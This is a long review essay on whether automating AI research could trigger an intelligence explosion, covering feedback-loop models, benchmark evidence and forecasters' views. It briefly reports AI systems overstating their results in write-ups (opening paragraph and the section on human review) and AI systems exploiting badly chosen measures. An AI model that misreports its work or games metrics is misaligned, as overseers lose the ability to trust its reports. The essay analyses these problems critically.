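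Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) found much weaker performance at invention. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let each spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

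The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded, while most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail and go unreported. A human research team with the same budget and no knowledge of the answer might also have achieved only a fraction of the gain. But a company with no human researchers would need its AI systems to make such discoveries occasionally, and one of these two models made almost no progress.

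*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents two research questions on which the human authors had not yet published. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may have firm ideas about how to answer their own questions. Still, the agents failed at the research itself, since they could build and run whatever they wanted.

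A test of Mythos Preview before its release supports the same conclusion. According to *METR*, a short profile of the organisation, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine learning task, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, implement and test those insights. But the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

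### Taking the easy gains first

AI systems generally do best where they can check an answer quickly and with few resources, and worse where they have to invent something or judge whether a result is meaningful. But the models in Epoch AI's test failed to find a good new training method, even though the benefit of one is easy to measure, and Opus 5.5 beat the experts at choosing experiments on open-ended tasks. Being able to score answers seems to help most when small changes to a known method lead steadily towards the answer, so that a system can make thousands of attempts and keep whatever works.

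Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR explain this kind of pattern with an "apple-picking" model of research, in which AI takes the easy gains first. For example, suppose there are twenty possible improvements to a training program, each of which makes it 10% faster. People can find the twelve easy ones at a rate of one a month and the eight hard ones at one every two months, so without AI they would need 28 months to find them all.

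If an AI system then finds every easy improvement within a week but none of the hard ones, the program becomes about three times as fast almost at once. People have only the hard improvements left to find, so progress is half as fast as before the AI system arrived, even though the work will finish a year earlier. Anyone who measured the first week would have predicted explosive progress, while someone who looked only at the following months might have concluded that AI was slowing research down.

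More copies of the same system wouldn't help in this example, because none of them can find the hard improvements. Progress depends on how quickly each new generation of AI extends the range of problems it can solve, and on how many improvements that range contains. If the gains from one generation are enough to build another that can solve harder problems, the jumps may come close enough together to look like steady acceleration. If not, progress stalls between jumps whenever people can't do the remaining work themselves, and after full automation there would be no people to do it.

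One-time, easy gains are therefore a serious alternative explanation for some of the acceleration at Anthropic. This explanation fits the 52-fold speed-up of a small training program better than it fits a year of faster progress across many benchmarks and several models. It is also hard to reconcile with TasteVal, where models improved quickly at a skill that is useful for both hard and easy problems.

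In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months by November, and that public models could succeed half of the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. The tasks were new and harder than METR's earlier ones, but a computer could check the answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They were also improving at tasks that are hard to score, which is evidence that progress is not confined to work that can be tested automatically.

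It is less clear how fast AI systems are improving at tasks that have no reliable score, because it is hard to plot a trend without one. Epoch AI found that several measures had accelerated since 2024, but warned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. Progress in research judgement could therefore slow for some time without anyone noticing, while benchmark scores kept rising.

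Anthropic argues that AI's weakness at choosing research directions may matter less than it seems. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. Even if Claude never became good at choosing directions, people could spend nearly all their time on that and leave the rest to AI. This is a good argument that progress can be fast while people remain in charge, but it applies less well to full automation, where nobody would supply the missing judgement.

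Deciding which results to trust also takes judgement. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Removing the reviewers would end that delay, but AI systems would then build their successors on findings that nobody else had checked. If they overrated their own results, as both models did in Epoch AI's test, they would waste some of the time saved following up false leads, and they would waste more if mistakes became harder to detect with each generation.

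## 2026: putting the whole feedback loop into one calculation

METR measured the pace of progress at one company, and each test of AI researchers measured a particular skill. Whether progress could keep accelerating without growing budgets depends on how much each gain in capability contributes to the next. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate this by tracing an improvement through the whole feedback loop.

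Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and extra research effort leads to better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and an acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

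The returns to research are the r of the earlier models. Eth and Davidson needed only r > 1 because they assumed that doubling efficiency doubles research effort, which means the other two terms multiply to one. If doubling efficiency raised research effort by only about 40%, the two terms would multiply to a half. An r of 1.2 would then give a loop strength of 0.6, and progress would slow unless outside inputs kept growing.

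### From 15% to 9%

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at about one, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute had all roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where models trained with e (about 2.7) times as much compute score about 6.5 points higher. They assume that better algorithms raise scores as much as an equivalent increase in compute. That assumption is weaker if many algorithms help only in large training runs.

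They had almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they calculated how large the response would have to be. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

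For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point.

The loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. A loop of that strength can't sustain an acceleration, because each round of feedback is smaller than the last. But the feedback eventually raises total software progress to about 2.3 times what outside inputs, such as new chips, would have produced alone.

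### Too high on average, perhaps too low today

The 9% is probably an overestimate for the period it covers. Anthropic expected the true gain to be less than fourfold. The gain also applies to people's work, which is only one of the inputs to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, quadrupling labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 2.9% a point.

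Some of the gain also came from using more AI, but the calculation should include only the gain from better AI. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The comparison also mixes two models, because the staff who reported the fourfold gain were using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

An average over 16 points can hide a rising trend, though. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the figure for the last four would be 17%, above the threshold.

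Later polls at Anthropic give some reason to take this seriously. The reported boost rose from about fourfold in March 2026 to about twelvefold in October. That threefold rise would amount to 15% per point if the models gained about seven points in those months, and more if they gained fewer. But the polls were informal, and they measured the boost to labour, so the effect on research effort as a whole would have been smaller.

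The estimate of the returns to research is also uncertain. The next table keeps research effort growing threefold a year and varies the growth of algorithmic efficiency across the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Returns to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
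| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest training runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (whole training process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a response of 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but a response of 2.9% would not. Choosing a different published estimate can therefore reverse the paper's conclusion that the loop is still too weak. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

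### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Naam (2026) drew a more sceptical conclusion from the same model. Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply about 1.8 times.

If the other two terms stay the same, a gap of 5 to 10 times means one more point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3%. Two plausible corrections would bring the 9% down to about that range. Counting labour as a third of research effort lowers it to 2.9% per point, for a gap of about five. If AI also doubled researchers' output rather than quadrupling it, the response would fall to 1.4% and the gap would grow to about 11.

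The paper describes another method that can give this range. Like Ho and Whitfill's work on compute, it measures an input's contribution by its share of the research budget. The response to capability is then the share spent on running AI multiplied by the value of one more point, measured in extra AI labour. Estimates based on a 2023 study put that value at about 15 to 30%. If running AI takes a tenth of the research budget, the response is 1.5 to 3% per point, and the gap is about 5 to 10 times.

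Nearly all of the disagreement can therefore come from the term with the least evidence. No company publishes the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI, and OpenAI's statement suggests that the share is rising quickly. The figure of 15 to 30% combines results from two studies of different tasks and model generations.

Naam's argument also draws on data from inside OpenAI. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises the main points: AI could still automate only short pieces of research, returns were diminishing, further acceleration would take exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published less than six weeks after Naam's article, is evidence against the last point. Naam replied that Anthropic had made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

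Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had cost more than the last. Like the growing cost of better chips, this finding confirms that research gets harder, but it doesn't show that research gets harder too quickly for an automated workforce to keep up.

In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. An extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index implied that the best models of 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That was 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI, about 12 minutes. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratio was 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

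These large gaps are a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of useful research. But Naam lists the objection that some of the tasks staff give to AI may be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon could be very short. Naam also considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published their data.

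A more basic problem is that such data measure how much AI can do now, while the loop's strength depends on how much more it could do after one further improvement. A model that fails at most long research tasks may be close to succeeding at many of them, so a small improvement could have a large effect. Naam acknowledged that better data could change the conclusion, but still expected AI to improve faster than almost any other technology.

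### What full automation would change

Naam asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would lead to runaway progress, but today's figures are for laboratories where people still do much of the work. If AI systems did all the research, the share of the budget spent on running them would presumably rise.

If AI systems took over the third of the budget that used to go on salaries, and one more point still added 15 to 30% more AI labour, that point would raise research effort by 5 to 10%. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, the loop strength would be between 0.33 and 0.65.

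This ignores that better algorithms can also let the same chips run more AI researchers, as in Eth and Davidson's toy example. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop in an appendix and point out that it could make the total strong enough when the main loop alone is too weak. If efficiency rises as fast for running models as for training them, this second loop adds another third to the total loop strength, bringing it to between 0.66 and 0.98. Raising the returns to research from 1 to 2.1 would bring it to between 1.4 and 2.1.

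On these assumptions, full automation brings the loop close to the threshold, and whether it falls above or below depends on the value of r, which was already in dispute. The result assumes that AI labour keeps its one-third weight however plentiful it becomes. If labour and experimental compute are strong complements, labour's weight would shrink as the number of AI researchers grew.

Some evidence suggests that running more AI currently adds little. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, and better models might keep finding improvements for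 longer.

### Spurts and narrow gains

The loop's strength can also change as progress continues. An acceleration that meets the condition today may still stall once AI has improved everything it knows how to improve.

In Cunningham and colleagues' example above, two training processes cost the same, but AI can improve only one of them. The first time AI halves the cost of that process, training as a whole becomes 33% more efficient. The next halving adds 20%, and the two after that add 11% and 6%. By then, the process AI can improve is too small a part of the total cost for further halvings to matter much.

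The feedback loop weakens in proportion to the share of training cost that comes from the process AI can improve. Suppose the loop's strength would be 3 if AI could improve all of training. If AI can improve only a process that makes up half the cost, the strength is 1.5, which is enough to accelerate work on that process. Once the cost of that process has halved, it makes up a third of the total and the strength is 1. After a second halving, it makes up a fifth and the strength is 0.6, so work begins to slow down even on the process AI can improve.

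Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster or getting better answers out of it. They expect less help with new architectures, which can take large experiments to test. If AI later learned to improve architectures too, another burst of progress could begin. Full automation would remove the human labour from both kinds of work, but it would not make AI equally good at both.

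An acceleration could also last but stay confined to the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. Suppose efficiency doubles 2 times in the first year, 3 times in the second and 4.5 times in the third. If each doubling adds 4.5 points of broad capability in the first year, 3 in the second and 2 in the third, broad capability rises by 9 points every year. People using the models for ordinary work would see steady progress even as engineers tracking training costs saw a rapid acceleration.

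This could happen if practical skills depended on data that better algorithms could not replace. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though even a narrow one would cover a lot, including much of mathematics and software development. It might also spread to other areas, for example if a system optimizing only for benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that needs far fewer examples to learn.

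### Chips, factories and money

Even if software can't sustain an acceleration alone, AI could design better chips and help build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note, gives a separate probability for each of these feedback loops being strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

| What AI improves | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
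|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% |

The combined chances are higher because the note adds the returns from each loop. If software had an r of 0.7 and chip technology an r of 0.5, neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their total would be 1.2.

For chip technology, Forethought started from an r of about 5, based on the industry's history. It assumed that thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to chip research, which lowers r to 3, then doubled r to 6 because better chips can also train more capable models. It reduced r to 4 because the easiest improvements would run out over time. Experts believe that current chip technology is near its fundamental limits, so Forethought lowered its estimate somewhat further, without giving a figure, but still thought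 r was comfortably above one. Those limits could make the acceleration short. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that conventional chips have only about eight doublings of energy efficiency left.

If robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as much, which gives production an r of one. Any improvement in the robots pushes r above one, unless raw materials become scarce faster than better technology can compensate. The human population once grew in a similar way. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, as more people produced more food and more ideas.

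These probabilities are all judgements, and they leave out regulation and other human decisions that could slow progress. They also cover whether progress would accelerate, but not how soon. A company can change its software in hours, but a new chip design has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests the slower loops may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for software.

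Adding up the returns is a convenient shortcut when several technologies improve one another. In an April 2026 working paper, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek gave a more general condition, which Cunningham and colleagues use for their own model. The condition uses a matrix of elasticities, where each entry shows how much a 1% rise in one stock, such as software or chips, speeds up the growth of another. An acceleration sustains itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all direct and indirect feedback, is greater than one.

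For example, suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate at which software improves by 0.8% and the rate at which chips improve by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises the rate for chips by 0.8% and the rate for software by 0.3%. Progress in either technology would slow if the other stopped improving. If both improve by 1%, each rate rises by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%, which corresponds to a dominant eigenvalue of 1.1, so progress in both accelerates.

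The same method can include money. More capable AI earns more, its owner buys more computing power, and larger training runs make the AI more capable. This loop could sustain an acceleration even without better algorithms. With Cunningham and colleagues' value of 6.5, each extra point would have to raise the money available for training compute by about 15%, the same threshold as for research effort.

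A single company might come fairly close to this. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If the companies' models gain ten points a year, revenue grows about 11% per point, though much of that growth presumably comes from customers adopting abilities that already existed. Investors also supply much of the money, so budgets depend on what they expect AI to earn.

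The whole economy is far from the threshold. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If models gained 30 points in that time, each point would add less than 0.03% to output. The effect could become much larger once AI can do most jobs, so these figures are weak evidence about the years after full automation.

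Companies also have to turn money into working data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition could weaken the economic loop however much companies were willing to spend.

### A threshold that a chart might not show

Epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for AI research:

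R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives checking, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If the result is above one, a small gain leads to larger gains in later generations of AI, and if it is below one, the gain's effects fade.

If improvements take effect immediately, this is the same condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived, with the help from AI in the numerator and the growing difficulty in the denominator. Burtsev separates out the benefit that gets lost along the way. If reviewers can check only half of an AI system's ideas, χ can be no more than about 0.5, however good the ideas are. People could remain involved without lowering χ much if they checked and used the results efficiently.

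Burtsev's model also includes the time an improvement takes to reach the next system. Suppose the reproduction number is 2 and each cycle takes six months. A small lead can then at most double every six months, no matter how much research the company does in between. This fits Ord's earlier point about generation time.

In this model, more staff or computing power can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress is poor evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold. A loop that has only just crossed it would also be hard to recognise, because its gains would grow very slowly at first.

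Burtsev ran simulations for several strengths of AI's help (a), with a six-month delay and a fixed limit on capability. AGI here means reaching half of that limit, and superintelligence means reaching 80% of it.

| Strength of AI's help | When the reproduction number exceeds one | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | never | 21 | 53 |
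| 3 | briefly, before AGI | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | from the start until after AGI | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | from the start until after superintelligence | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Comparing the rows is more useful than reading the dates as forecasts, because Burtsev chose a 24-year baseline to match surveys of experts and had no direct estimates of the main inputs. With a strength of 3, the reproduction number peaks at only about 1.06 and soon falls below one, yet superintelligence arrives 71 years earlier than it would without AI's help. Even with a loop that never reaches the threshold, it arrives 22 years earlier.

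Progress eventually slows in every row, because the model has a fixed limit and research gets much harder near it. A new architecture could raise the limit and make progress accelerate again, so there might be several bursts separated by slower periods.

Burtsev also applied the model to several organisations that learn from one another. The group as a whole could have a reproduction number above one even if no single organisation did, for the same reason that software and chips can accelerate together. In one scenario, organisations that shared their advances put in 20% less research effort than more secretive laboratories, but got from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years rather than 6.1. A calculation for a single company, like the one for Anthropic, could therefore miss part of the feedback loop.

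## Late 2026: what forecasters expect once humans no longer do the research

Because so many inputs are uncertain, forecasters have to judge which one would run short first. METR's assessment of Anthropic led several of them to expect full automation sooner, but it did much less to settle what would happen afterwards.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a careful case for acceleration in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that if expert-level AI researchers cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. Citing Ho and Whitfill's estimates that the returns to research are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, they calculate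 that if returns stayed that high and nothing else ran short, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The pace of progress depends heavily on whether anything else runs short. Ho and Whitfill correct for a fixed supply of chips by dividing the returns by three, which would put the returns at about 0.4 to 0.6 and make progress slow down. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on experimental compute mixed, because it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. How much compute an AI system needs to test its ideas therefore matters a lot.

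### Mathematics as a preview

AI can check its results very easily in mathematics, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel sees the rapid progress there as a preview of AI research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes how his forecast changed. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel thinks a year of automated research could bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That is somewhat more than Davidson and Houlden's median inputs imply, but well within the range of their simulation.

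In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need them less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but a company can profit from a better training method that nobody understands.

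Patel gives the Transformer as an example of a discovery within reach of such systems. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified its main ingredient, a technique called attention. If important methods are often new combinations of known parts, a system that knows every part and can keep trying new combinations should find many such methods. This is plausible, though the right parts are much easier to pick out in hindsight. The Transformer is also a favourable example because, unlike the Chinchilla law, it shows its advantage even in small tests.

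### When checking costs money

Suppose a company has $1 million to spend, each idea costs $1 to generate, and one idea in 10,000 works. If checking an idea also costs $1, the company can try 500,000 ideas and should find about 50 that work. If checking an idea takes a $10,000 training run, the company can try only about 100 and has a 1% chance of finding one that works. To find one on average, it would need ideas 100 times as likely to work. The more each check costs, the more research depends on judgement about what to try.

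An experiment's result is also less certain than a computer-checked proof, because a method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. AI research therefore lies between mathematics and a field like biology, with work on kernels close to mathematics and work on new architectures further from it.

Even in mathematics, finding an answer can take a lot of work. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words). Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls success that takes this much work "grind". Under his stricter criterion for recursive self-improvement, each system must help build a successor that can make comparable improvements with less work. Progress can accelerate without meeting this criterion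 if resources grow faster than the work required. A company can expand its resources by moving work from people to machines, but only until no human work is left to move.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argued that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty, because AI systems learn to exploit a badly chosen measure. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggested several measures that would be hard to game, including how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

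Prediction is easy to score, but the score doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The general relativity test is much harder to exploit, but each attempt requires a newly trained model, so a company couldn't use it to sort through thousands of ideas. Genewein and colleagues also doubt that a similar model could pass.

Patel's better argument is that improvements found on one task often help with others. Researchers developed the Transformer to beat the best translation systems, and it also proved good at predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. If improvements usually spread like this, an AI system needs only a reasonable measure of intelligence, not a perfect one. But these are two of the field's greatest successes, and people tend to forget the methods that helped with one test and nothing else.

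Wu also asked who would supply the data. Patel answered that better filtering and better synthetic data explain most of the improvement in public pretraining datasets, and that machine learning researchers do this work without being experts in other fields. AI systems that could replace those researchers could presumably do it too. This answer applies better to pretraining than to later training. Millidge noted in his essay on data that companies still pay doctors and other experts to write examples for later training.

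### Losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to AI development but friction keeps progress closer to linear than exponential. One reason Lambert gives is that automated research works on targets that are too narrow. An agent can lower a model's test loss, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. In Lambert's experience, over 90% of the difficulty of training a model after pretraining lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially in gaining it without damaging the model's other abilities.

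Lambert recalls the enthusiasm between 2017 and 2022 for software that automatically searched for better network designs and training settings, which never changed his job. He accepts that language models can do much more, but thinks researchers will still be needed for their intuition and their ability to manage complexity.

Lambert thinks the biggest obstacle to rapid improvement is that large numbers of agents are hard to use well. A researcher can benefit from directing three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Full automation would remove the human limit because AI systems would assign the tasks, but Lambert expects those systems to run into the same problem, partly because copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas.

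For example, suppose a model is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 ideas. If 1,000 copies each propose one, they produce about 632 different ideas. Ten thousand copies produce nearly all 1,000, so ten times the workforce yields only 58% more ideas. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a reply to Patel, likewise argues that agents with the same training converge. He compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

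The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against the strongest version of this worry. Lambert wrote that it would be nearly impossible to focus 10,000 AI workers in a data centre on a single problem, and OpenAI then did roughly that. Nobody has reported what 1,000 agents would have achieved, so the result doesn't show how much the other 9,000 added. Models of the loop already allow for some duplicated work through the exponent λ. A company could reduce that duplication by training its agents differently or by running fewer agents at higher speed.

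By October, Lambert was more optimistic about engineering. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman within a few years at running training across many chips. This would make experiments far easier, but he does not think the resulting models would be dramatically different in nature. His forecast is therefore compatible with existing methods improving quickly, then progress slowing when only a new kind of method would help.

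Three researchers at smaller AI companies raised related doubts when Patel asked them for the most likely reason if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, suggested that the things models do worst might keep holding them back. Their judgement is weaker than people's, and they can't check their own work well enough. New models amaze people for about a month and then start to seem dumb, and Schulman thought this cycle might repeat more often than anyone expects.

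Weak judgement is mainly a reason to expect full automation to come later, since a company whose AI systems lacked the judgement to do research would still need people. Weak self-checking could also matter after full automation, because systems barely able to do today's research might be unable to tell whether their more advanced results were right.

Beren Millidge of Zyphra imagined AI that excels at everything people can turn into a benchmark or training exercise but does poorly elsewhere. He considered this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already improves models at tasks they weren't trained on. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten wondered how far the current recipe, a Transformer plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Many people assume that a system even 0.1% better than every human researcher would overcome all other obstacles, because a company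 could run so many fast copies of it. But if further work on the current recipe brought little, the copies would have to invent a different one, and the models in Epoch AI's test did poorly at invention.

All three were answering a question that assumed slow progress, so their answers are possible causes rather than forecasts.

### Kokotajlo, Erdil and the fixed pool of chips

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave forecasts in a conversation that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Erdil, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, now works at Google DeepMind. Patel asked how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He summarized their answers as around 20% for Erdil and over 50% for Kokotajlo. Erdil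 himself said 10 to 20% over the next three years.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether AI systems doing the research could get many orders of magnitude more out of a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data before the gains faded. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence that they could. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as models' need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerates. That may be right, but a shortage of data could still prevent the acceleration from starting.

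Erdil is less sceptical than his 10 to 20% suggests, because that is the chance that full automation comes in time and that an explosion then follows. By an explosion he meant something like ten years of progress in six months. If full automation had an even chance of arriving within three years, his figure would imply a 20 to 40% chance of an explosion following it. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which starts at full automation, the chance of ten years' progress within a year was only 18%. Kokotajlo's figure requires both full automation in time and a subsequent explosion to be likely. Even if full automation had an 80% chance of arriving in time, the chance of an explosion following it would have to be at least 63%.

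Erdil's median date for what Patel calls full automation is 2040. That is consistent with a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 if he thinks progress will otherwise depend on slower inputs, such as chips and data. Naam estimated that the loop of AI building better AI is far too weak to sustain itself, but he still expects rapid progress.

Two weeks earlier, Kokotajlo's group had shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

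METR's assessment prompted the change, but its range is wide. A milestone that was three years away at the old pace would be one year away if progress were three times as fast, but 2.3 years away if it were 1.3 times as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted, and by July they had revised this to about 75%. Yet by the group's calculation, the AI-driven acceleration that METR reported was five months ahead of the scenario.

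In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of these changes but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He pointed out that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates lead to very different dates. He also wondered why people had waited for METR to confirm what the companies had been saying for months.

### What 25 researchers expected

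AI researchers were divided before any of these measurements. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 doubted, for technical reasons, that growth would be explosive. Eleven discussed computing power as a possible limit, and five discussed data.

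Fifteen people distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can generate plenty of both. One researcher at a leading company thought that once a model crossed the threshold of being able to rank its own answers, human time would stop limiting progress. By contrast, a PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which.

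Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The companies' staff may know things outsiders do not, but they also work where managers encourage talk of self-improvement, and several academics said that academic culture rewards scepticism. Because colleagues tend to share views, the 25 interviews provide far fewer than 25 independent opinions.

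The sample is not representative either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on related topics, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are so more useful as a list of reasons than as a poll. Judgement about ideas, which Lambert and Schulman also raised a year later, was near the top of that list.

### Fast research, slow effects

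AI progress could accelerate without daily life changing as fast. Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often make together in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*: that AI will soon speed up its own development, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) mainly dispute the last of these. They argue that the pace of social change depends more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. For instance, AI might design new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies found better ways to run them. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

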